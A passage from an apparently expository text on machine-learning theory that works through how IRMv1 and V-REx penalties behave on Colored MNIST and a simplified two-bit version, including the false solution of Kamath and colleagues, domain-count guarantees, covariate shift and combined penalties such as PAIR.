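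A model that always outputs zero has zero penalty in every domain, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. This is true even where adding a constant would lower the risk. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule out such models, but left open whether some non-invariant predictor could do well on both terms. Kamath and colleagues proved that every invariant predictor passes the multiplier test, but that some predictors that pass are not invariant. They also found a variant of Colored MNIST in which the test selects a predictor that relies on colour more than the ERM predictor does.

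### How many domains does the guarantee need?

Passing the test in the training domains is useful only if it implies invariance in the other domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove such a result for linear models. They assume that Y is a linear function of hidden variables Z1 plus noise that is independent of Z1 and has mean zero. The d-dimensional input X is a linear mixture of Z1 and other variables Z2, which may be correlated with Z1 and the noise in any way. They also assume that a linear map can recover Z1 from X.

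Let Φ have rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. If the number of training domains is more than

d − r + d/r

and the domains differ enough from one another, then a classifier that is optimal on Φ in all of them gives an invariant predictor for every domain the assumptions allow.

The proof works by contradiction. If the predictor were not the invariant one, each training domain would give a vector that Φ has to map to zero. If Φ has rank r, it can map only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, but the vectors from sufficiently varied domains span more dimensions than that. Almost any choice of domains is varied enough.

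The number of domains is the harder requirement to meet. With 20 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs at least 13 domains, and one of rank 1 needs at least 40. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 inputs, ten inputs were causes of the label and ten were effects. With only three training domains, IRMv1 recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM.

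The theorem doesn't cover Colored MNIST, because the experiment uses a nonlinear network. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the argument to nonlinear models but could not prove the step they needed. Kamath and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't cover even the two-bit version, because flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise. The evidence that IRM works on Colored MNIST with two domains therefore comes from experiments and from calculations specific to that problem.

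### When IRM does no better than ERM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for a simple kind of classification problem. Each example has invariant and environmental features, all Gaussian, and the means of the environmental features depend on both the label and the domain. The model sees a mixture of all the features, and the analysis assumes unlimited data.

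If the mixture is linear and there are more training domains than environmental features, IRM's solution uses only the invariant features. With as many domains as environmental features, or fewer, the lowest-risk solution that satisfies IRM's constraint also uses environmental features. Perfect optimisation then makes things worse because it finds that solution.

Several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and for label 1 their averages are 1 and 3 in the first domain and 3 and 1 in the second. For the other label, the signs are reversed. The sum of the features averages 4 for label 1 in both domains, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. It misclassifies only 0.2% of the training examples, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses an invariant feature with an average of 1 and the same variance.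 If the signs of both averages reversed in a test domain, the classifier on the sum would be wrong 99.8% of the time. A third training domain in which both averages were 1 would reveal the instability, because the sum would average 2 there.

V-REx would also miss the problem, because the sum has the same risk in both training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx, though in one linear case they also assume that the variance of the environmental features is the same in every domain.

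They tested the threshold with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% as long as their link to the label held. With up to six training domains, IRM generally matched ERM and failed badly when that link was reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

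Colored MNIST exceeds this threshold because it has two training domains and only one spurious feature. Its features are not Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the comparison may help explain why two domains can be enough there and not on a task with many spurious features.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, the region where it uses only the invariant features can cover all but about four in a million training examples, so the penalty is almost zero. In a test domain far from the training ones, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every example, and if the environmental correlations are strongly reversed, it misclassifies at least about 97.5% of the test examples.

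This proves that a near-optimal solution can be bad, but not that gradient descent would find it. The construction also works only when the training domains barely overlap, as Kamath and colleagues point out. In Colored MNIST, every combination of colour and shape class is common in both training domains, and the test domain changes only the proportions, so a predictor has no unfamiliar region in which to switch rules.

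*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists further ways invariance and robustness penalties can fail. The domain labels may not reveal which features are unstable, the representation may collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative, and the optimiser may solve the non-convex problem poorly.

Finding the invariant predictor helps only if it is the best choice for unseen domains. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition that guarantees this, including for nonlinear models. For every possible domain, the set of possible domains must also contain a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature provides. Their example is a dog photographed on grass. A studio could reproduce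 the wind and lighting in front of a blank screen, leaving only the dog's appearance as evidence. If every possible photograph showed an animal in its natural habitat, the background would always help, and ignoring it would be a mistake. In Colored MNIST, the domain with a flip rate of 0.5 corresponds to the studio, because colour there carries no information about the label.

### A shared classifier or equal risks

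The regression example shows how the two principles differ. The table compares a rule that uses only the cause with one that uses only the measurement.

| | Ŷ = X1 | Ŷ = X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first domain | 10 | 1 |
| Risk in the second domain | 20 | 1 |
| Best multiplier in each domain | 1 and 1 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| Variance of the risks (V-REx) | 25 | 0 |
| Sum of squared derivatives (IRMv1) | 0 | 8 |

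The risks of Ŷ = X1 differ only because Y itself is noisier in the second domain. The IRM penalty for this rule is still zero, since the best coefficient is 1 in both domains. V-REx penalises the difference in risks. Ŷ = X2 is the only linear rule without a constant term that has equal risks, so a very large β leads V-REx to the wrong feature. If a worse instrument then measured Y with a noise variance of 100, the risk of Ŷ = X2 would rise from 1 to 100.

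IRMv1 penalises Ŷ = X2 because multiplying the prediction by slightly less than 1 would lower its risk in both domains. The V-REx penalty does not measure whether a model could be improved in this way. But the improvement is small, from a risk of 1 to about 0.95 in the first domain, and IRMv1 gives Ŷ = X1 a lower loss than Ŷ = X2 only if λ is above 3.5.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that REx doesn't distinguish between a domain the model fits badly and one that is inherently noisy, since either can produce a high risk. REx can therefore worsen predictions in a less noisy domain to match the risk in a noisier one. IRM compares only the average label given the features, which noise around that average doesn't change.

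REx has the advantage under pure covariate shift, when only the distribution of inputs changes. The raw input already satisfies IRM's constraint in this case, so the constraint does not favour one model over another, while REx still penalises a model that fits one domain worse than the rest. Neither penalty is reliable when the distribution of the invariant features shifts. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) gives an example in which some inputs are noisier than others, so the invariant predictor has unequal risks across domains and V-REx fails to learn it. The paper also finds that, under such a shift, IRM's penalty responds less strongly to spurious classifiers than a penalty on risks reweighted to correct for the shift.

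## Where do the two penalties agree and disagree on the same small problem?

On standard Colored MNIST, V-REx and IRMv1 lead to the same ideal solution. If the label noise drops from 0.25 to 0.1, the two penalties can move a model in opposite directions. Both results follow from a simplified version of the task, in which Kamath and colleagues replaced each image with two bits so that the problem can be solved by hand.

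### Two bits in place of an image

The shape X1, the colour X2 and the label Y are each +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. As before, shape disagrees with the label with probability α and colour with probability p_e, independently of each other given the label. The formulas are simpler with correlations than with flip rates:

r = E[X1·Y] = 1 − 2α
s_e = E[X2·Y] = 1 − 2p_e

The correlation r is the same in every domain, but s_e varies. In standard Colored MNIST, r is 0.5, while s_e is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two training domains and −0.8 in the test domain.

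The predictor is f = aX1 + bX2. Its sign gives the predicted class and its size gives the confidence. This form covers every function of two bits that changes sign when both bits do. Such functions are a natural choice for a problem that treats the two classes alike. The loss is ½(f − Y)², so the best output for any input is the average label given that input.

The squares of X1, X2 and Y are all 1, and the average of X1·X2 is r·s_e. Expanding the loss therefore gives

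R_e = ½(1 + a² + b²) − ar − b·s_e(1 − ar)

Only the last term depends on the domain, so the gap between two training risks is

R_1 − R_2 = −b(1 − ar)(s_1 − s_2)

The V-REx penalty is β times a quarter of the square of this gap. It is zero if b = 0, which means the model ignores colour, or if a = 1/r. In the second case, the part of the label that shape leaves unexplained, Y − aX1, is uncorrelated with colour in every domain, so using colour affects all the risks equally.

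For IRMv1, multiply f by w and differentiate the risk at w = 1. The result is the average of f² minus the average of f·Y:

G_e = a² + b² − ar + b·s_e(2ar − 1)

A positive G_e means that the predictions are too large overall in domain e, and a negative one means that they are too small. If G_e is zero in two domains with different flip rates, subtracting one equation from the other leaves b(2ar − 1) = 0. Either b = 0, and then a is 0 or r, or else

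a = 1/(2r) and b² = ½ − 1/(4r²)

The two penalties disagree because the domain-dependent part of the risk vanishes at ar = 1, while the domain-dependent part of the IRMv1 derivative vanishes at ar = ½.

### Label noise of 0.25: the same answer

With r = 0.5, the formula for b² gives −½, so IRMv1 has no solution that uses colour. Its penalty is zero for only two predictors, the one that always outputs zero and the one with a = 0.5 and b = 0. The second has the lower risk.

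The V-REx penalty is zero for many more predictors than the IRM penalty, including every shape-only predictor, however confident. The risk term therefore determines which of them V-REx selects. With b = 0, the risk is lowest at a = 0.5, where it equals 0.375. The risks are also equal across environments when a = 2, but the risk is then at least 1.5. At a large penalty weight, both methods therefore select a = 0.5 and b = 0.

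| | a | b | Risk at p_e = 0.1 | Risk at p_e = 0.2 | Risk at p_e = 0.9 | Variance of training risks | Sum of squared IRMv1 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 |
| Shape only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ERM predictor has an IRMv1 derivative of about 0.042 in the domain where colour is less reliable and about −0.042 in the other. The predictor does much worse at test time than a model that always outputs zero.

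The paths to the shared solution are also similar. When colour and shape conflict, the best predictor starts to follow shape at β = 62.5 for V-REx and at a λ of about 40 for IRMv1. With cross-entropy, the V-REx figure was about 47. With either weight at 10,000, the colour coefficient is still about 0.01 and the test risk is 0.381. This problem alone would give little reason to choose one penalty over the other.

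### Label noise of 0.1: opposite directions

Kamath and colleagues then lower the label noise to 0.1 and use training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. Shape now predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The correlation r is 0.8, so IRMv1 has another pair of solutions, a = 0.625 with b = 0.331 or b = −0.331. The solution with positive b is the *false solution*, which passes the IRMv1 test exactly but still uses colour.

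| | a | b | Risk at p_e = 0.2 | Risk at p_e = 0.25 | Risk at p_e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Shape only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| False solution | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

The false solution has a total training risk of 0.318, against 0.360 for shape alone, and both have zero IRMv1 penalty. Shape alone therefore has the higher IRMv1 objective at every λ. At test, the false solution is worse than ERM, which has no penalty at all. (Kamath and colleagues print a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their ERM predictor gives 0.30 at a flip rate of 0.9. Its loss is 0.28 at a flip rate of 0.8.)

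The false solution uses colour but still passes the test because its two errors have effects on the derivative that cancel exactly. When colour and shape agree, it outputs 0.956 in the direction they both indicate, which is slightly too large because the average label there is 0.946 at a flip rate of 0.2. When they conflict, it outputs 0.294 in the direction of shape, which is too small because the average label at the same flip rate is 0.385, and a single multiplier cannot correct both errors.

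The errors also cancel at test, where they are much larger. Colour and shape agree on only 18% of the test examples, and those are split evenly between the two labels, so the best output for them would be zero, but the false solution outputs 0.956. On the remaining examples it outputs 0.294, although the average label is 0.976.

Because G_e is a straight line in s_e, a predictor with a zero derivative at two flip rates has a zero derivative at all of them. Kamath and colleagues use this to show that adding training domains cannot remove the false solution from IRMv1's list, only change which solution on the list has the lowest training risk. Here the false solution has the lowest risk while the average training flip rate is below about 0.288. Adding a third domain at 0.15 would not change that, but adding one at 0.5 would raise the average to 0.317 and give shape alone the lowest risk.

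The two penalties start from the same ERM predictor and move the colour coefficient in opposite directions. Kamath and colleagues traced the best IRMv1 predictor as λ increased and found that it moved smoothly from ERM to the false solution, relying more and more on colour. λ must be large for this to happen because the ERM predictor's derivatives are already close to zero, at about ±0.0013. The false solution has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM predictor only when λ is above about 1,900.

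Under V-REx, the same coefficient shrinks:

| β | a | b | Risk at p_e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| 613 | 0.737 | 0.179 | 0.257 |
| 10,000 | 0.795 | 0.046 | 0.195 |
| No limit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 |

Shape alone has a lower V-REx objective than the false solution once β exceeds about 613. The false solution's total training risk is 0.0419 lower, but its risks have a variance of 0.0000684, and 0.0419 / 0.0000684 ≈ 613. The false solution isn't the best V-REx predictor at any smaller β either, because the ERM predictor has both a lower total risk and a lower variance. V-REx needs a large β here because the training flip rates differ by only 0.05, half the difference in standard Colored MNIST. Even at β = 10,000, colour still noticeably influences the V-REx predictor.

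This failure does not show up in accuracy. At a label noise of 0.1, the ERM predictor, the false solution and the shape-only predictor all follow shape when the features conflict, so each is right on 90% of the test examples. They differ only in their confidence when they are wrong.

### When the false solution exists

The false solution needs b² to be positive, which means r² > ½. For a shape feature that is right more often than not, the label noise must therefore be below

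α = ½ − 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.146

Kamath and colleagues credit this calculation to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's original authors, who sent them the closed form after they had found the counterexample numerically. At exactly this noise level, the false solution is the same as the predictor that uses only shape, and the two diverge as the noise falls.

A false solution matters only if it also has the lower training risk. This happens when the average training value of s_e exceeds r√(2r² − 1), which sets an upper limit on the average flip rate:

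| Label noise α | Accuracy of shape | The false solution wins if the average flip rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | does not exist |
| 0.14 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.146 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.06 |

As shape becomes more reliable, colour must also be more reliable before using it helps. The original training flip rates are 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15. If these rates stayed fixed and only the label noise changed, IRMv1 would select the false solution at noise levels between about 0.052 and 0.146. The standard noise level of 0.25 is well outside this range, so IRMv1's success on the original dataset does not reveal the problem.

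### Why the penalties act differently on weak features

The two penalties also differ for a model that has barely begun to use a feature. Wang and colleagues study this by writing each penalty as a series in the feature's coefficient. Take a model with a single feature, coefficient b, and let c_e be the feature's correlation with the label in domain e. When features and labels are ±1, the series have only a few terms:

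IRMv1: mean(c_e²)·b² − 2·mean(c_e)·b³ + b⁴
V-REx: Var(c_e)·b²

The IRMv1 expression is the average squared derivative over the domains.

The V-REx formula requires the *null risk*, the risk of a model that always outputs zero, to be the same in every domain. Here it is always ½. If null risks differ, the V-REx penalty, unlike the IRMv1 penalty, can gain a term proportional to b itself, which may push the coefficient up or down.

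On standard Colored MNIST, colour has correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with the label in the two training domains, so the leading term of its penalty is 0.5b² under IRMv1 and 0.01b² under V-REx. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both domains, so its leading term is 0.25b² under IRMv1 and zero under V-REx. IRMv1 therefore penalises a weak colour feature 50 times as heavily as V-REx does, but it also penalises a weak shape feature, half as heavily as it does colour.

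A model with a small coefficient makes underconfident predictions. Scaling them up would reduce the loss in every domain, so the IRMv1 derivative is far from zero whether or not the feature is stable. V-REx only compares losses across domains, so a feature that is equally useful in all of them adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its coefficient.

| Coefficient | Colour, IRMv1 | Colour, V-REx | Shape, IRMv1 | Shape, V-REx |
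|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0037 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0153 | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0196 | 0 |

The negative b³ term brings the IRMv1 penalty down again at larger coefficients. For shape, the penalty returns to zero at 0.5, the correct confidence. For colour, it falls to about 0.005 near 0.7 but never reaches zero, because no single coefficient is right in both domains. IRMv1 therefore separates stable from unstable features mainly when the classifier uses them at full strength. At a coefficient of 0.7, the best confidence for colour on the pooled data, the REx and IRMv1 penalties on colour are equal.

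For a model whose only input is colour, the best coefficient changes very differently under the two penalties as the penalty weight grows. Under V-REx it is 0.7/(1 + 0.01β), which declines steadily to 0.35 at β = 100 and 0.007 at β = 10,000. Under IRMv1 it barely changes at first, staying at about 0.685 just below λ = 50, and then jumps to about 0.014. The larger value remains a local minimum at any higher λ, so gradient descent that starts from the ERM coefficient could stay there. If shape is also available, the model can use it to reduce both terms, and the best IRMv1 predictor moves to shape without a jump.

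Wang and colleagues predict the same contrast for networks. As in their analysis of V-REx, they treat b as the product of two trained weights, which turns the three IRMv1 terms into terms of fourth, sixth and eighth order. Because the sixth-order term is negative, they expect that under IRMv1 a feature's influence may rise and fall as λ grows and then drop sharply, while V-REx shrinks it gradually. In their experiments on small artificial tasks, the IRMv1 paths were non-monotonic. In one of their MNIST runs, IRMv1 also began to harm digit recognition earlier in its range of penalty weights than some other methods did.

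When null risks are equal, neither the V-REx nor the IRMv1 penalty has a second-order term in the two weights. In Wang and colleagues' model, a feature starts to grow from zero if its average correlation with the label exceeds the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Neither penalty changes that condition, so neither can stop the model from starting to use colour, though both can reduce colour's influence afterwards.

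### A trap near zero

For a shape-only predictor on standard Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 objective has a single minimum, at a = 0.5, when λ is at most 16. Above 16, the penalty creates a second minimum near zero, at roughly a = 1/λ. The penalty is high between the two minima, so a model that starts with very small outputs and the full penalty can settle near zero, even though shape is perfectly stable.

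V-REx has no such trap in this problem, because its objective has exactly one stationary point in a and b for each penalty weight β. Setting the gradient to zero gives the least-squares predictor for some effective flip rate, much as with cross-entropy, and exactly one such rate fits each β.

Sampling error makes the zero predictor an even bigger problem for IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues shifted the domains slightly to imitate finite samples. As they increased λ, the best IRMv1 predictor at first stayed close to the one for the exact domains, then suddenly became the zero predictor. The calculations above assume unlimited data, so they omit this effect.

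### Cross-entropy and trained networks

Squared loss makes the formulas short, but the usual Colored MNIST experiments use cross-entropy. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of false solution there, though only at label noise below about 0.077. In their example, the noise is 0.05 and the training flip rates are 0.1 and 0.2. The coefficient on shape is 2.94 in the invariant predictor, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%. The false solution has the same coefficient on shape and adds one of 2.04 on colour. Its average training risk is about 0.14, against 0.20 for shape alone, but its risk at a flip rate of 0.9 is about 0.52.

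The two-bit model also gives the predictor the shape class directly, whereas a network has to learn it from pixels. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained fully connected networks on images with squared loss, using 100 random choices of settings and training splits for each method. With the original noise and flip rates, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. In the case with label noise of 0.1, IRMv1 lost this advantage, as the theory suggests, but its test loss was about the same as ERM's, whereas the ideal solutions would do worse than ERM.

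One explanation is that these networks process shape and colour together, so they don't match the two-bit model. When Kamath and colleagues used a network with separate branches for the greyscale digit and the colour, the failure of IRMv1 became easier to see. It was clearest when they also made colour the stable feature and the digit the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with cross-entropy. The counterexample proves that the IRMv1 objective can have the wrong optimum, but its practical effect depends on the network and the loss.

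### Does combining the penalties repair the failure?

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose an objective called IRMX that combines both penalties. They prove that on the two-bit problem, for any label noise strictly between 0 and 1, the predictors that satisfy both penalties are exactly the ones that the original IRM constraint allows.

For squared loss, this follows from the formulas above. A predictor that uses colour has equal risks only if ar = 1 and passes the IRMv1 test only if ar = ½, so it cannot meet both conditions. The only predictors that do are the one that uses shape alone, at the correct confidence, and the one that always outputs zero. The risk term then selects the shape predictor.

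Chen and colleagues describe the original failure using a *Pareto front*, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In the counterexample, the predictor that uses only shape is not on the front for average risk and the IRMv1 penalty, because the false solution has a lower risk and the same penalty, so no way of balancing those two objectives can produce the shape predictor. Adding the variance of the risks as a third objective puts the shape predictor back on the front.

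This repairs IRMv1. V-REx works without the repair, because with a large β it already gives a predictor that uses only shape on the two-bit problem. IRMv1 also checks the confidence of a shape-only predictor, but the risk term already does this.

Recovering the original IRM constraint is not always enough. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value, so the rules 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are both invariant. But X2 is zero more often in some domains than in others. The risk of the X1 rule is always 0.47, while that of the X2 rule is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ rises with the frequency of zeros. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the X2 rule. In a domain where X2 is almost always zero, that rule's risk approaches 0.5, the same as for a model that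 always outputs zero. If θ varies between the training domains, a large enough V-REx penalty would rank the X1 rule higher, because that rule has the same risk in every domain.

Chen and colleagues tested the combination on networks, using the standard dataset and the version based on Kamath and colleagues' failure case. They compared fixed penalty weights with their own optimiser, PAIR, which first trains with ERM and then rebalances the three objectives at every step. The table gives test accuracy averaged over ten runs.

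| | Standard Colored MNIST | Failure case |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights (IRMX) | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Best invariant predictor | 75% | 90% |

In the failure case, adding the V-REx penalty raised IRMv1's accuracy by almost five points. But the combination with fixed weights scored below V-REx alone on both datasets. PAIR scored 0.6 and 0.8 points above V-REx, which is within the reported variation between runs. Chen and colleagues searched widely over fixed weights on the failure case and found none that beat PAIR, so PAIR may help mostly by reducing the need for tuning.

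The ideal ERM predictor, the false solution and the shape predictor would all score 90% in the failure case, so these accuracies do not directly test the false solution. The ERM networks scored only 73.3%, so they must have differed from the ideal ERM predictor in more than confidence. IRMv1 also scored slightly above ERM, although ERM has the lower ideal test loss.

A regression task in the same paper gives better evidence for keeping both penalties. The target is sin(X1) + 1, and a second input, X2, has no effect on it. The two training domains cover different regions of the plane but overlap for X1 between −2 and 2, where an invariant predictor should ignore X2. Chen and colleagues plotted the best predictors from each method. Those trained with IRMv1 or V-REx alone still varied with X2 in the overlap, while the one trained with PAIR on both penalties depended almost entirely on X1.

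## What did the first Colored MNIST comparisons find?

On the original dataset, V-REx and IRMv1 both raised test accuracy from under 20% to just under 70%, and the first comparison found no clear difference between them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reused the small fully connected network and settings from the IRM experiment and replaced only the IRMv1 penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

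| | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

The REx paper's figures for IRMv1, ERM and the greyscale model are identical to those of Arjovsky and colleagues, so the paper probably copied them. Arjovsky and colleagues reported them as means and standard deviations over ten runs.

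V-REx's lead of 1.8 points is smaller than the standard deviation of IRMv1's runs. If the V-REx figure also comes from ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about zero to 3.6 points, and a single V-REx run would beat a single IRMv1 run about three times in four. V-REx's results varied less between runs, even with settings chosen for IRMv1, but the table is weak evidence that V-REx is more accurate.

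Group DRO and ERM both failed, but scored somewhat above the 10% test accuracy that the ideal calculation predicts. The networks did this by making some use of shape. They also scored above 85% in training, which is higher than either colour or shape allows, so they must have memorised some of the images.

### What the penalties still lose

V-REx's test accuracy is 4.3 percentage points below the greyscale model's, and IRMv1's is 6.1 points below. Some of this loss occurs because the networks still use colour, and some because they recognise the digits less accurately.

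A rough split is possible because a fixed classifier's accuracy, like its risk, is a straight line in the colour flip rate. The average flip rate is 0.15 in training and 0.9 at test, so the line can be read off at 0.5, where colour carries no information. V-REx would score about 70.2% there and IRMv1 about 69.0%. Colour therefore costs V-REx about 1.5 points at test and IRMv1 about 2.1. The remaining 2.8 and 4.0 points would be missing even if colour were useless. (This treats training and test images as equally easy. The greyscale model's accuracies differ by only half a point, so the error should be small.)

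Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by plotting, for each domain, how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. An invariant model would give the same curve in every domain. The IRMv1 curves were much closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that too few examples had such outputs for training to detect the difference.

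These accuracies depended on knowledge of the test domain. The REx paper strikes through results obtained by tuning on that domain, and says that its comparison assumes access to the domain, as the IRM experiment did. For this reason, it calls the task "methodologically unsuited for benchmarking". The table does show that, with some settings, both penalties make a network rely less on colour, while ERM and group DRO fail to do so.

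### Adding covariate shift

Each domain in the original dataset has the same mix of digits and the same share of red images, which makes the task easier for some methods. Arjovsky and colleagues note that one could also solve it by matching the distribution of the network's outputs for each label across domains, but that this would fail if the mix of digits changed.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* therefore tested three variants in which the mix does change. The link between colour and label still varies as before, so each variant combines covariate shift with the original problem:

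- **Class imbalance.** The share of digits from 0 to 4 differs between the training domains. This also changes how common each label is.
- **Digit imbalance.** The digits 0 and 5 are left out, and the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7 differs between domains. Each shape class loses and gains equally, so the labels stay balanced.
- **Colour imbalance.** Red and green each come in two versions, and the mix of versions differs between domains. The version says nothing about the label.

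The parameter p sets the level of imbalance. At p = 0, the training domains share none of the affected inputs, so under class imbalance one domain would contain only digits from 0 to 4 and the other only digits from 5 to 9. Larger values of p make the domains more alike.

With the original IRM settings, V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRMv1 in all three variants. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) state in the abstract of the conference version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* that REx can outperform IRM when the two kinds of shift occur together.

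The IRM settings might have been bad for the new variants, so the paper tried 340 random combinations of settings. The network had between 128 and 4,096 hidden units, training lasted between 201 and 601 steps, and the penalty weight ranged from 100 to 1,000,000. The learning rate, the weight decay and the step at which the penalty increased also varied. A combination counted as a success if it scored above 50% on the test data.

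| | Level p | REx successes | IRMv1 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

Even the smallest difference, about seven successes against none, is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, all seven successes would come from REx less than 1% of the time. But 50% accuracy is a low threshold when shape allows 75%, and under colour imbalance 98% of the REx runs failed to reach it. Someone without access to the test domain would also have no obvious way to find the few combinations that worked.

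But when the imbalance was mild (p above 0.5), IRMv1 often succeeded with more of the combinations than REx did. According to the appendix, this is because an extra condition for success excluded any run that was more accurate on test images than on training images. Such a run had usually learned a rule like "not colour", which is right on 15% of training images and 90% of test images. REx produced more of these runs, which fits the switch to the reverse rule that Xie and colleagues saw.

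Excluding these runs is sensible, but the condition is a little too strict. A classifier that ignores colour has the same expected accuracy in training and at test, so a good one could be excluded by chance. A model that still uses a little colour is less likely to be excluded because its training accuracy is higher.

### Why the frequency of inputs matters to REx

Risk depends on how often each input occurs, but IRM's constraint does not. A network that misclassifies sevens has a higher risk in environments where sevens are more common, and V-REx penalises that difference in risk.

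The REx paper illustrates this with a model that can only choose how often to answer "costly" rather than "cheap". Suppose that calling a cheap item costly incurs a loss of 1 and calling a costly item cheap incurs a loss of 4. Suppose also that costly items make up 30% of one training domain and 50% of the other.

| | Risk at 30% costly | Risk at 50% costly | Risk with only cheap items |
|---|---|---|---|
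| Always "costly" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Costly" 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Always answering "costly" is the best policy in both training domains. ERM and group DRO choose it, and it satisfies IRM's constraint. Requiring equal risks gives the 80% policy, which has a risk of 0.8 for any mix. The 80% policy does worse in training than always answering "costly", but its worst-case risk is lower.

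A model with enough capacity and data could learn to tell the items apart, and the conflict would disappear. The paper therefore presents covariate shift as a problem for models with limited capacity or data.

The paper's second example combines both kinds of shift. An input takes one of three values. For one value, the label's probabilities change between domains, and for the other two, only how often they occur changes. REx and IRM both learn to predict even odds for the value whose label probabilities change. REx then divides its capacity equally between the other two, while IRM divides it according to how often each occurred in training.

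This plausibly explains why REx gains some accuracy, but it is a less convincing explanation for why IRMv1 never beats chance. Reading some digits worse than others should lower accuracy by a few points, whereas a score below 50% suggests that the network still relies on colour.

### When the input reveals the domain

Imbalance also helps a network tell which domain an image came from. At p = 0, the network can do this perfectly in all three variants. IRM's constraint then rules nothing out, as with the scans that carry the hospital's name, and the network can use colour in whatever way suits each domain.

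In the two-bit problem, each colour has two shades, and the shade is an imperfect clue to which training domain an image comes from. The first shade appears on 90% of the images in the first training domain and 10% in the second. The problem keeps the standard label noise and flip rates and uses squared loss.

| | Risk in first domain (p_e = 0.2) | Risk in second domain (p_e = 0.1) | Answer in a conflict, first shade | Answer in a conflict, second shade |
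|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.375 | 0.375 | shape | shape |
| A predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.267 | 0.163 | colour | colour |
| V-REx with a very large β | 0.268 | 0.268 | colour | shape |

The predictor in the middle row uses the shade to identify the domain. On the first shade it uses the best predictor for the first domain, scaled down by 3%, and on the second shade it uses the best predictor for the second domain, scaled up by 1%. This scaling makes both IRMv1 derivatives exactly zero. The predictor's total risk is 0.43, against 0.75 for shape alone, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective at every λ. This failure occurs at the standard label noise of 0.25, unlike the false solution that Kamath and colleagues found.

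V-REx does not recover the shape rule either. It equalises the risks with the least added loss by relying less on colour when the second shade appears, which raises the risk in the easier domain and leaves the risk in the harder one almost unchanged. If both shades were equally common at test, this predictor would be right 42.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the ideal IRMv1 solution.

In the ideal calculation, both penalties fail under strong imbalance, and IRMv1 fails more completely. The search results were similar, as REx rarely succeeded and IRMv1 never did. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a model that fully exploits the shade, and a network that stops training early may not meet either condition. But the calculation can explain scores below chance, while unequal treatment of digits cannot.

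### Pure covariate shift

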